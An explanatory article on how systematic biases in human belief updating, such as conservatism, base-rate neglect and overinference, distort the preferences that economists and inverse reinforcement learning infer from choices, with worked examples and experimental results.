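# Inferring human preferences when people's belief updating is systematically biased

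## How are preferences inferred from behaviour, and where do beliefs come in?

Preference inference means estimating what people value from what they choose. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to a tax or price that has never existed, and machine-learning researchers use it to give software a goal that is hard to write down. In nearly all of these methods, a choice depends on how much the person values each outcome and how probable they think it is, neither of which an observer can see. Researchers usually assume that the person has the probabilities right and attribute the rest of the choice to values. Because people revise their beliefs in systematically wrong ways, researchers who make this assumption can mistake a false belief for a preference.

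Someone takes the long way to a vegetarian café, along a street with a noodle shop that is closed that day. They may want the café and be avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the short route, or they may have wanted noodles, not known the shop was closed, and settled for the café. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built small grid-map scenes like this and computed what an observer could conclude from them. The conclusion depends on what the walker believed. The detour is evidence of a strong liking for noodles if the walker was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it gives no information about noodles if the walker thought the shop was closed.

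### From values to choices

Economists call the number that describes how much a person values an outcome its utility, and machine-learning researchers call it a reward. The expected value of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by the probability the person gives each one. Suppose the diner in the example is choosing between the noodle shop, which might be closed, and the café, which is certainly open. Noodles are worth 10 to the diner, the café is worth 6, and a wasted trip to a closed shop is worth 0. If the diner thinks the noodle shop is 80% likely to be open, going there has an expected value of 8, so the diner should go there rather than to the café.

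People do not always take the better option, so most methods add some randomness. The Boltzmann choice model makes the probability of each option a proportional to exp(β × its expected value):

P(a) = exp(β × EV(a)) / Σ exp(β × EV(b)), summing over all the options b

The number β is choice precision. With two options, only the difference in expected value matters, here 2, so at β = 0.5 the diner picks noodles with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 2)), or about 73%. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and at β = 5 the diner picks noodles more than 99.9% of the time. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls this the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains software by reward. The size of β means little by itself. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that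 choices depend only on β times the differences in utility, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Many choices also have consequences that arrive later. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard way to handle this. The value of taking action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + d × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

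Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of being in the next situation s′, and d is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks future rewards. The term p(s′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to reaching s′ by taking action a in situation s. Replacing EV with Q in the Boltzmann formula gives a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation.

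Two research fields work backwards from behaviour to preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Dynamic discrete choice, its counterpart in economics, estimates utility from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust give an example of each. Economists estimated what Danish car owners want under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed how the market would look under other tax rates. In IRL, researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

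The two fields explain the randomness differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the person makes no mistakes but reacts to passing circumstances that the researcher cannot see. If those circumstances follow a particular bell-like distribution, the result is exactly the Boltzmann formula. IRL researchers usually derive the same formula by adding a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the reward. Neither account describes how people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) states that the Boltzmann model captures a failure to optimise and is not a model of learning.

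The term p(s′ | s, a) represents people's beliefs, which researchers must specify. They commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is convenient because researchers can then estimate p from records of what actually happened. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, but without some restriction of this sort, behaviour may not determine preferences at all.

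### Bayes' rule, and rules that bend it

Where would a person's probabilities come from? The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which takes the probability a person assigns before seeing some evidence (the prior) to the one the person should assign afterwards (the posterior). It is simplest in odds, on a logarithmic scale:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the noodle shop opens four days in five, the prior odds that it is open are 4 to 1. The diner sees dark windows from the corner. The windows are dark on 20% of the days when the shop is open and 80% of the days when it is closed, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4 and the posterior odds are 1 to 1. The noodle trip now has an expected value of 5 against the café's 6, and at β = 0.5 the diner chooses the noodle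 trip 38% of the time.

Experiments show that people depart from this rule in regular ways. To describe the departures, the economist David Grether introduced a version with two weights in 1980, and Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, uses it to organise the experimental literature:

log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds + γ × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the case where the prior weight δ and the evidence weight γ both equal 1. Conservatism, or underinference, is γ below 1: the person revises less than the evidence warrants. Overinference is γ above 1. Base-rate neglect is δ below 1, so that the prior counts for too little. (Benjamin says "underinference" throughout and keeps "conservatism" for one theory of why it happens.) The diner at the corner, with the same tastes and the same β, would behave as follows:

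| How the diner updates | δ | γ | Belief that the shop is open | Chance of choosing noodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| Conservatism | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 58% |
| Overinference | 1 | 1.5 | 33% | 21% |
| Base-rate neglect | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 21% |
| Conservatism and base-rate neglect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 38% |

Overinference and base-rate neglect give the same result here because the prior and the evidence point in opposite directions, so overweighting the evidence changes the total in the same way as underweighting the prior. The two errors in the last row cancel only because the evidence exactly balances the prior. Benjamin stresses that the absolute sizes of both weights matter in general, so a person can underweight the evidence and the prior at once without contradiction.

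To measure one weight alone, researchers pick problems in which the other has no effect. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, the log prior odds are zero and δ drops out. In a problem from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, of which eight are red and four are blue. The probability that they came from the mostly red urn is 97%, but according to Edwards most people's intuitive answer is roughly 70% or 80%. An answer of 70% corresponds to γ = 0.25, and 80% to about 0.41.

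There is another common way to write down a sluggish belief. Kovach (2021), in *Conservative Updating*, studies people who stop partway between the prior and the correct answer:

posterior = w × prior + (1 − w) × Bayesian posterior

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) labels a rule of this form anchoring to the prior. With w = 0.5, the diner who sees dark windows goes from 80% to 65%, close to the 67% of the conservative diner in the table. The results are not always this close because, as Strzalecki (2024) observes in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, the mixture rule mixes probabilities and the two-weight rule mixes their logarithms. Under the mixture rule with w = 0.5, someone who starts at 50% cannot get past 75% in a single step, however strong the evidence. Under the two-weight rule with γ = 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 takes the same person to 99%. If δ is 0.5, the two-weight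 rule also lowers a belief of 80% to 67% after a completely uninformative observation, whereas the mixture rule leaves it unchanged.

Kovach also lets w depend on the signal, which allows for confirmation bias. In his example, a person starts with a 62.5% belief in some state of the world. Bayes' rule would raise that to 80% after one signal and lower it to about 33% after the other. If w is 0.2 for the agreeable signal and 0.6 for the disagreeable one, the beliefs become about 77% and 51%, so the person still leans towards the original view after evidence that should have overturned it. The mixture rule handles overinference badly because it would need a negative w, which can produce negative probabilities.

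### Wrong prior, wrong model, wrong rule

Weighing evidence badly is only one cause of false beliefs, and the conservative diner's 67% could have had other causes.

In the case of a wrong prior, the diner misremembers the shop's opening record and thinks it opens eight days in nine. The diner then applies Bayes' rule correctly to the dark windows, which lowers the odds that the shop is open from 8:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

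A diner with a wrong model of the world has the opening record right but wrongly believes the windows are dark on a third of open days and two thirds of closed days. The likelihood ratio is then 1/2 instead of 1/4, and Bayes' rule again gives 67%.

With a wrong updating rule, the diner knows all the true frequencies but gives the evidence half its proper weight (γ = 0.5), and again arrives at 67%.

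An observer who sees only which way these diners walk cannot tell them apart, but the diners would respond differently to help. The true opening record would correct the wrong prior, and the true facts about the windows would correct the wrong model. Neither would help a diner who already knows both and underweights them.

More evidence does not correct every error. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) describes a learner who watches a fair coin but considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly and, with enough flips, becomes certain of 0.6, the candidate that fits the data best. If the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally well, the belief never settles and swings between near-certainty in each. A learner who has settled on 0.6 will willingly bet on heads at even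 money, and an observer who assumes the learner knows the true odds would have to attribute the bet to a taste for gambling.

The distinction between a wrong model and a wrong updating rule is less sharp than the diner example suggests. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, show when a rule that violates Bayes' rule gives the same posteriors as applying Bayes' rule to some wrong model. With two hypotheses, the condition is essentially that the prior lies between the posteriors that different observations would produce. Conservatism meets this condition, but base-rate neglect can violate it. If lit or dark windows were only very weak evidence, a diner with δ = 0.5 would end up below their 80% prior whichever they saw. A Bayesian cannot expect to move in the same direction whatever they observe.

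If one wrong model matches, usually several do, and Bohren and Hauser show that identifying one requires more data, namely the person's forecast of their own future beliefs. For the diner, this means asking how often the windows will be dark. A diner with the wrong model would say 40% of days, while one who knows the frequencies but underweights them would say 32%, which is correct.

Distrust makes it even harder to tell biased updating from sound reasoning. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) consider a Bayesian who suspects that the evidence may not come from its claimed source. Such a person may look conservative while reasoning correctly. Noor and Yang identify one observable difference. The overall rarity of a signal matters to a distrustful Bayesian, whereas only the likelihood ratio matters under Bayes' rule with full trust or under Grether's two-weight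 rule. For example, a text asking for money is more suspicious from an acquaintance than from a relative, because acquaintances send such texts less often.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) notes that if the analyst may attribute any view about how signals arise to a person, then any prior and posterior strictly between 0 and 1 can be made to look Bayesian. Saying that the person has a wrong model then rules out almost nothing. The distinction between a wrong model and biased updating is useful only where the analyst has some independent information about what the person thinks the evidence means.

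### Where the errors enter a choice

The whole account forms a chain:

evidence → belief → expected value → action

Belief errors arise when a person forms probabilities, whether through the prior, the model of the evidence or the rule that combines them. A wrong probability then makes the expected values wrong, even if the person's tastes are clear and stable. Choice noise arises later, as random error in acting on the probabilities the person holds. Standard methods have a parameter only for the noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that researchers working on learning from human feedback treat β as a single fixed number for how noisy people are overall. Evans and colleagues object that people's departures from the best choice are more systematic than random noise.

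With two options, noise pulls choices towards 50–50 but never past it, so the option with the higher expected value is never chosen less than half the time. After seeing dark windows, a diner who updates by Bayes' rule gives the café the higher expected value, and so picks noodles at most half the time, whatever β is. The conservative diner picks them 58% of the time. An observer who assumes Bayesian beliefs cannot explain the 58% by adjusting β and has to adjust the tastes instead. With β at 0.5 and the café still worth 6, the observer will conclude that noodles are worth 13.3 to this person. They are actually worth 10, and the observer overestimates by 3.3 only because the diner updated too little on the dark windows.

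## How do people actually revise their beliefs?

The conservative diner's evidence weight of 0.5 was an illustration. Psychologists and economists have measured people's actual weights since the 1960s, and their estimates of γ range from about 0.25 to more than 2. Part of this variation comes from differences between people, and the rest from the strength of the evidence, the number of possibilities people had to consider, and even the wording of the question.

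### Measuring the weights with urns

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers tell a participant what two urns contain and how likely each urn is to be picked. They then pick one at random, draw one or more balls from it, and ask how likely it is that the balls came from each urn. Because the participant has been given the right prior and the right model of the evidence, any remaining error should come from the updating rule, as long as participants understand and trust the instructions.

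The researchers then fit the two-weight rule to the answers by regression, taking the log odds of each answer as the posterior and adding an error term. Suppose the urns are equally likely and the ball is four times as probable under one of them. Bayes' rule gives that urn a probability of 80%, or log odds of 1.39. A participant who answers 70% has log odds of 0.85, so γ is 0.61. Suppose the same participant then sees the same ball when that urn had only a 25% chance at the start, and answers 55%. With γ at 0.61, this answer requires δ to be 0.59. The participant has underweighted both the prior and the evidence, but the two errors almost cancel, so the answer is close to the 57% that Bayes' rule gives. A regression estimates both weights from thousands of answers, and it can only separate them if the prior varies.

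Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards reported in 1966 that people in such tasks revise their beliefs too little, which they called conservatism. In a 1980 experiment, Grether found that students gave the prior too little weight, although they did not ignore it. The students saw six draws from one of two bingo cages and chose which cage they came from, instead of stating a probability. One cage held four balls marked N and two marked G, and the other held three of each. Suppose the first cage had a two-in-three chance of supplying the draws, and the sample was three N and three G. The sample matches the second cage exactly, but Bayes' rule still gives the first cage 58%. Someone who ignored the prior would give it 41% and choose the second. Because Grether observed choices, his data could identify only the ratio of the weights students gave to the prior and the sample. Someone with large weights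 and a lot of choice noise can choose in the same way as someone with small weights and less noise.

Benjamin concludes from a meta-analysis of this literature that people underweight both the signal and the prior, and calls underinference "by far the dominant direction of bias". Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, count 500 experimental treatments from 21 papers in the part of Benjamin's review closest to their own work. When participants in those papers saw a single signal, it pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time, so the data don't cover weaker single signals.

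In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an anchoring experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. No choice of δ and γ produces this result, because the wheel carries no information. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, the logarithm of that is zero, and the wheel drops out of the rule. Modeling this kind of anchor requires a separate term, since the mixture rule covers only anchoring to the prior.

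### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Augenblick and colleagues filled a gap in the research on weak evidence. In their main experiment, a computer chose between a green deck and a purple deck with equal probability and showed the participant one card. The decks usually mirrored each other. If 55% of the green deck were spades, for example, 55% of the purple deck were diamonds, so a spade meant a 55% chance that the deck was green. Each of the 500 participants made 12 such judgments, and the experiment covered 16 strengths of evidence, from almost worthless to about 95% reliable. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, partly so that people would not have a convenient number to anchor on.

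If S is the size of the log likelihood ratio, the average strength that people perceived was close to

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

Dividing by S gives the evidence weight, γ = 0.88 × S^(−0.24), which falls as the evidence gets stronger. For someone who perceives strength exactly as this formula has it, the beliefs come out as follows:

| Correct belief after seeing the card | γ | Belief the person forms |
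|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.90 | 51.9% |
| 55% | 1.29 | 56.5% |
| 64% | 1.00 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 75.5% |
| 95% | 0.68 | 88% |

People overinfer from signals that are less than about 64% accurate and underinfer from more accurate ones. Earlier researchers had worked mostly with signals above that point, which would explain why they kept finding conservatism. The noodle shop's dark windows are an 80% signal. With a γ of 0.81, the diner would put the chance that the shop is open at 56% and would choose the café slightly more often than not. A Bayesian would put the chance at 50%, and a diner with a γ of 0.5 would put it at 67%.

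Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people usually know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how much it should count. If they know that their idea is rough, they will adjust it towards some typical strength, which makes them overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. In the mathematical version, the exponent is the share of the variation in people's estimates that reflects real differences in strength (measured in logs), so it would be 1 for someone who judged strength perfectly. The pattern should then be stronger in people whose estimates are poorer, and it was stronger in participants who gave more erratic answers, had less practice at the task or scored lower on a short reasoning test. Of the participants who saw a completely uninformative card, 96% answered exactly 50%, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from a general urge to react to any news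 at all.

Base-rate neglect cannot explain this pattern in the main experiment, because both decks were equally likely and δ drops out. In a follow-up with another 500 people, Augenblick and colleagues set the chance of the green deck at a half, a third or a quarter. The switch from over- to underinference moved only slightly, to 68%. The estimated prior weight was 0.98 or 0.94, depending on the method, so base-rate neglect was mild. Participants neglected the prior only when the card was strong evidence.

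Another worry is that people treat card problems like a maths exam. So the researchers asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each of a series of made and missed shots, and compared the answers with those of a calculator based on past games. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, and fans gave it about 1.6 times its proper weight. They gave fourth-quarter baskets less than two thirds of their proper weight.

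Markets are harder to test because nobody knows the correct probability. Augenblick and colleagues instead use a property of Bayes' rule. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the believed probability. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence is. A belief that starts at 50% and goes to either 70% or 30% moves by 0.2², or 0.04, while uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.21, which is also 0.04. A belief that rises by three points and then falls back has moved by 0.0018, but uncertainty is back where it started. If movement is larger on average than the fall in uncertainty, that suggests overreaction, and if it is smaller, underreaction.

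They applied the test to more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and to options on the S&P 500 share index with 955 expiry dates. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game, when news tends to be weak, and too little close to the end. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when it did for the fans. Bayes' rule implies a slope of 1 when movement is regressed on the fall in uncertainty. The researchers found slopes between 0.81 and 0.95 for the sports and 0.68 for the options (0.73 after adjusting for risk).

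Market prices are good evidence that the pattern holds when the stakes are real, but they are weaker evidence about beliefs than the experiments are. A price reflects traders' attitudes to risk as well as their probabilities, and preference inference has to separate the two. Base-rate neglect can also cause excess movement. The experiments settle the questions that the market data leave open, and the result is convincing because the two kinds of evidence agree.

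These errors also affect people's choices. In an earlier version of the work, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three signals of varying strength before answering. Participants bought more weak signals and fewer strong ones than would have maximized their earnings. An observer who assumed that they judged the signals correctly would have to conclude that they like weak signals.

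### When the question changes

The weights shift with the strength of the evidence and with the wording of the question. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) showed the effect of wording in an experiment with imaginary firms. Each firm is either good or bad, and its monthly share-price growth averages 100 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Participants know this, and they know how many good and bad firms are in the pool. After seeing one month's growth, they say how likely the firm is to be good in one part of the experiment, and forecast next month's growth in another. The two answers should be the same number, because a firm with a 70% chance of being good has expected growth of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70.

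Whether people mostly underreact or overreact to information can depend on the question they are asked. When participants judged a firm, 61% of their answers underreacted to the information and 24% overreacted. When they forecast the firm's growth from the same information, 40% underreacted and 54% overreacted.

Difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain the gap. Fan and colleagues showed participants their own judgment of the firm while they were making the forecast, which left them almost nothing to calculate, and the gap hardly changed. People seem to take different shortcuts in the two tasks. In 30% of judgments about the firm, participants simply gave the prior. In forecasts that share fell to 22%, and two other habits appeared. In 20% of forecasts, participants answered 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if one month had settled what kind of firm it was. In another 12%,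 they repeated the growth figure they had just seen. Fan and colleagues describe all three habits as anchoring on different numbers in the problem. Anchoring can therefore produce underreaction or overreaction, depending on which number people anchor on.

This makes preferences harder to infer. Suppose an investor buys a firm's shares after good news. If a researcher asks how likely the firm is to be good, the investor may give a cautious answer, and the purchase will look like a taste for risk. If the researcher asks for a growth forecast instead, the investor may give a very optimistic one, which would explain the purchase without a taste for risk. The experiment doesn't show which of the two beliefs would guide a purchase. Fan says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information* that researchers must first understand how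 people represent the problem they face.

The number of possibilities also affects how people update. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, varied the number of bags that a ball might have come from between 2 and 11. With two bags, people generally underreacted, as usual. With three, a majority overreacted, whatever the strength of the evidence, and overreaction kept growing up to 11 bags. They suggest that people cannot attend to every possibility at once, so they concentrate on the one that the evidence fits best. An investor who sees a share price rise, for example, thinks mostly about the best kind of share and neglects the middling ones. People also reacted more strongly to surprising evidence. When there were only two bags and one was likelier at the outset, they overreacted to evidence against the likelier bag and underreacted to evidence for it.

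The way people learn a prior can change how much weight they give it. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed participants the prior as a grid of 100 black and white squares, with each white square standing for a successful project. Sometimes the grid stayed up for 30 seconds, long enough to count the squares, and sometimes it flashed for a quarter of a second. Participants then learned the result of a test on one randomly chosen project. A Bayesian's average posterior should depend only on the average of the priors they consider possible, not on their uncertainty around that average. But participants put less weight on the prior and more on the test when they had seen only the flash. All of them did the quick version first, so some of the difference could be due to practice.

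Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, propose limited attention as a common cause of these biases. In their model, people start with a sense, from experience, of how much news usually matters, and adjust it only as far as they attend to the features that determine the strength of this particular news. Someone who overlooks one feature will overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Augenblick and colleagues give a simple case in which the log strength of a signal is the average of several equally variable components, and the exponent in their formula is the fraction of the components that a person notices. A person who notices three out of four would have an exponent of 0.75, close to the 0.76 in the card experiment.

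Bastianello and Imas add that the pattern can fail when people overlook several features. Insensitivity to one feature can make people too sensitive to another, so that they overreact to both weak and strong signals. Bastianello and Imas support their model with a series of experiments. The model could well be right, but it makes inferring preferences harder, because a researcher would need to know which features of a situation people notice to predict even the direction of their error.

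### Telling one bias from another

Several biases can lead someone to change their mind too much after seeing evidence. They may overweight the evidence, underweight the prior, hope for a particular answer, or read too much into a streak. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) argues in *Belief Bias Identification* that researchers who allow for only one or two of these biases will attribute the effects of the others to the ones they included. Researchers can avoid this by asking for more than a single number.

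Participants in this experiment guess what percentage of the balls in an urn are red, and they also report how unsure they are. The guess and the uncertainty together define a beta distribution, a curve over all the possible percentages whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. With no information, both are 1 and the curve is flat. Bayes' rule adds 1 to a for every red ball and 1 to b for every blue one. A biased person does this instead:

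new a = γ × reds + δ × (old a − 1) + 1

new b = γ × blues + δ × (old b − 1) + 1

Suppose someone has seen two blue balls and updated correctly, so a is 1 and b is 3. The next five draws are four reds and one blue.

| How the person updates | a | b | Best guess for red | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 5 | 4 | 56% | 16 points |
| Overinference (γ = 2) | 9 | 5 | 64% | 12 points |
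| Base-rate neglect (δ = 0.5) | 5 | 3 | 63% | 16 points |

It is almost impossible to distinguish overinference from base-rate neglect using only a person's best guess. The person's uncertainty distinguishes the two, because someone who counts every new ball twice ends up too sure of the answer. A single report is enough to calculate the weights γ and δ. If a is 9, then 4γ = 8, so γ is 2. If b is 5, then γ + 2δ = 4, so δ is 1.

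The full model also lets red and blue balls carry different weights, and those weights can change when the last three balls are the same colour or when the participant has a reason to want red. Reading too much into a run of one colour counts as the hot-hand fallacy here. Another term applies to evidence that agrees with what the participant already thinks.

Gonzalez-Fernandez ran the experiment with 88 people at Maastricht University. In each of 30 tasks, a computer picked one of 99 urns, each holding 100 balls, of which between 1 and 99 were red. Participants saw one to three draws and reported a distribution, then saw three, five or seven more draws and reported again. Their first report served as the prior for the second. In half the tasks they also earned a cent for every red ball in the urn, which gave them a reason to hope it held more red balls.

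Across the whole group, a simple model with only γ and δ showed significant overinference and base-rate neglect. In the full model, which adds the other biases, only base-rate neglect remained significant. Under Bayes' rule, the weights on red and blue balls would both be 1. The weight on red balls fell from 37 in the simple model to 1.8 in the full model, with a standard error of 42. The weight on blue balls fell only from 76 to 69, while its standard error rose from 32 to 60. Overinference for blue balls therefore lost significance mainly because the estimate became less precise, so these results are not strong evidence that the overinference in the simple model was really due to other biases.

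Weights of 37 and 76 are not believable descriptions of how anyone reasons, and both models explain less than 1% of the variation in a and b. The uncertainty slider is the likely cause. A guess of 50% with a standard deviation of one percentage point corresponds to a and b of about 1,250 each, as if the person had seen about 2,500 balls, and a few reports like that can dominate a regression. Gonzalez-Fernandez offers another explanation for the poor fit, which is that people have different biases that cancel out in the average.

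This has some support, because the models fit far better when they are fitted to one person at a time. On average, the simple model then explains more than half of the variation, and the full model around two thirds. In the full model, about 65% of participants showed the hot-hand fallacy, 31% base-rate neglect and 27% overinference. Gonzalez-Fernandez also added the extra biases to the model one family at a time and counted how often an earlier diagnosis disappeared. Diagnoses of overinference disappeared in 32.5% of comparisons, compared with 7.2% for the hot-hand fallacy and 1.9% for base-rate neglect. Adding the effect of streaks removed 75 of 143 diagnoses of overinference. Here the estimates usually moved towards the Bayesian value, which mattered more than any loss of precision, so the evidence for misattribution is much stronger than in the group results.

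Some of the diagnoses will still be false alarms, because the full model involves twelve tests per person. If the tests were independent, a perfect Bayesian would fail at least one 46% of the time. With a stricter threshold that allows for this, the number of people with no detectable bias rises from 1 to 17. The hot-hand fallacy is still the most common bias, and the evidence for overinference remains fragile.

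Gonzalez-Fernandez also reduced the same answers to whether the urn is at least half red, and ran the standard regression on the log odds. The prior weight was 0.68, in line with the older literature, but the evidence weight was 2.2, far from the older estimates. Three to seven balls can be fairly strong evidence, so one would expect underinference based on the card experiment. But participants here had to consider 99 urns rather than two decks, and the overreaction fits what Ba and colleagues found when they added bags.

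The tasks that paid for red balls bear on whether wanting something to be true changes how people read the evidence for it. If it does, their beliefs depend on their preferences, and a method that treats the two as separate inputs rests on a false assumption. Benjamin finds the evidence divided. Psychologists report almost unanimously that people respond more to good news than to bad, while the results from experimental economics are mixed. Gonzalez-Fernandez found both optimists and pessimists, but roughly a quarter of these diagnoses disappeared in larger versions of the model. A general tendency to overinfer appeared in 52% of the pessimists and 17% of everyone else.

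### Wrong beliefs or poor choices?

In the experiments so far, people mostly stated their beliefs. Someone inferring preferences usually sees only choices, and a choice can hide a large error in belief. In the problem from Edwards, most people put the probability of the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, when it should be 97%. If they were offered a prize for naming the right urn, all of them would still choose the mostly red one. When the urns are equally likely at the start, this holds for any γ above zero.

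In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reexamined two sets of laboratory experiments, by El-Gamal and Grether and by Holt and Smith, in which people sorted evidence into two categories. Bayes' rule was the best single model of the choices overall, although a significant share of people chose badly in ways that match the familiar biases. In a later revision, Mu and colleagues reconcile this result with decades of evidence for conservatism and base-rate neglect. They explain that decisions can be nearly optimal under particular payoffs even when the beliefs behind them are not Bayesian, but only Bayesian beliefs lead to the best decisions under every payoff.

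Changing the payoffs can reveal the hidden error. Suppose the same people can choose between a gamble that pays 10 if the urn is the mostly red one and a certain payment of 9. At the correct probability of 97%, the gamble is worth 9.7 on average, so it is the better choice for anyone who cares only about the average payoff. Someone who believes the probability is 70% values the gamble at 7 and takes the 9. An observer who assumes this person believes the correct 97% will attribute the refusal to risk aversion.

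Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, they can also separate a wrong belief from choice noise by varying the sure amount and watching where people switch. Someone who has the right belief but chooses noisily will make mistakes on both sides of 9.7, while someone who believes the probability is 70% will switch at around 7. Outside the laboratory, the observer is still trying to find out what the outcomes are worth to the person, so a low switching point could mean that the person thinks the outcome is unlikely or that they place a low value on it.

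Applying a γ measured in the laboratory to behaviour elsewhere can give less accurate results than assuming Bayes' rule, as the card experiment shows. Suppose a researcher estimates a γ of 0.68 from cards that are 95% reliable and applies it to people who have seen a card that is 55% reliable. The corrected model puts their belief at 53.4%, and Bayes' rule puts it at 55%. By the fitted formula they actually believe 56.5%, so the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction and misses by about three points, twice the error of Bayes' rule. To avoid such errors, a model of biased updating needs weights that vary with the strength of the evidence, the kind of judgment and the person making it.

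## What goes wrong when a belief error is treated as noise in choosing?

An observer who assumed that the diner updated beliefs correctly overestimated how much the diner liked noodles. The size of such an error is easy to calculate for a ticket that pays a fixed prize.

A risk-neutral buyer is offered a ticket that pays out only if some state of the world, G, holds. The payout is worth 100 to the buyer, and G starts with a probability of 50%. The buyer then sees two independent signals, each three times as probable if G holds as if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the odds by 3, so they end at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But this buyer is conservative, with an evidence weight γ of 0.5, which halves the log odds. The odds therefore reach only 3 to 1, the square root of 9 to 1, so the buyer believes G is 75% likely and will pay up to 75 for the ticket.

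An observer who knows the signals and the buyer's highest price has one equation, probability × value = 75. If the observer uses the Bayesian probability of 90%, the inferred value is 83. If both signals had pointed against G, the Bayesian probability would be 10%, but the buyer would believe 25% and pay up to 25. The observer would then infer a value of 250.

| Signals | Correct probability | Buyer's belief | Highest price | Value the observer infers |
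|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for G | 90% | 75% | 75 | 83 |
| One for G | 75% | 63.4% | 63.4 | 85 |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| One against G | 25% | 36.6% | 36.6 | 146 |
| Two against G | 10% | 25% | 25 | 250 |

The buyer's taste is the same in every row. The inferred value equals the true value multiplied by the ratio of the believed probability to the correct one, so it is too low after good news and too high after bad news. An observer who saw only the purchases after bad news would probably conclude that the buyer loves long shots.

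Suppose the observer sees equal numbers of prices after two good signals and after two bad ones, and fits a single value V to all of them by least squares:

V = (0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 25) / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 85.4

This value predicts prices of 77 and 8.5, but the buyer pays 75 and 25. The typical (root-mean-square) error is about 12, which the observer will treat as noise even though the buyer names the same prices every time.

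More data of the same kind will not help, because the estimate settles at 85.4 instead of 100. The estimate also depends on the mix of good and bad news. If bad news came nine times as often as good, the estimate would happen to be exactly 100, and if it came ninety-nine times as often, the estimate would be 175. An observer who collected data in two periods with different news could easily mistake the difference for a change in the buyer's tastes.

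### Why a lower β does not help

The obvious reply is that the Boltzmann model already allows for imperfect people, so the observer should just lower β. For a ticket at price m, the model gives

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (p × V − m)))

where p is the probability of G. Noise blurs the point of indifference, which is the price p × V, while a belief error moves it, here from 90 to 75. At a price of 80 after two good signals, a Bayesian buyer and the conservative one compare as follows:

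| β | Bayesian buyer buys | Conservative buyer buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 49% |

Both buyers value the payout at 100. As with the diner, no β can explain the conservative buyer's choices on its own, so the observer has to change the estimated value, V. With V at 83 and β at 0.1, the Bayesian model exactly reproduces the conservative buyer's choices after good news at every price. The noise estimate is right, but the value estimate is too low, and the observer can't detect the error from the fit.

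A more refined version of the reply lowers β only where a bias seems likely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this for each comparison, using a language model to judge how likely the choice is to reflect a bias. This gives suspect choices less influence but doesn't correct them. If the observer ignored every purchase after bad news, the estimate would still be 83, and if they ignored all the purchases, they would learn nothing. The method can work when enough of the remaining choices are sound. In the paper's default tests, one label in four favoured the correct answer.

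*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same contrast for the human ratings used to train language models. Neural networks can often learn well despite a lot of random mislabelling, but standard training does not remove a consistent shift in the ratings in one direction.

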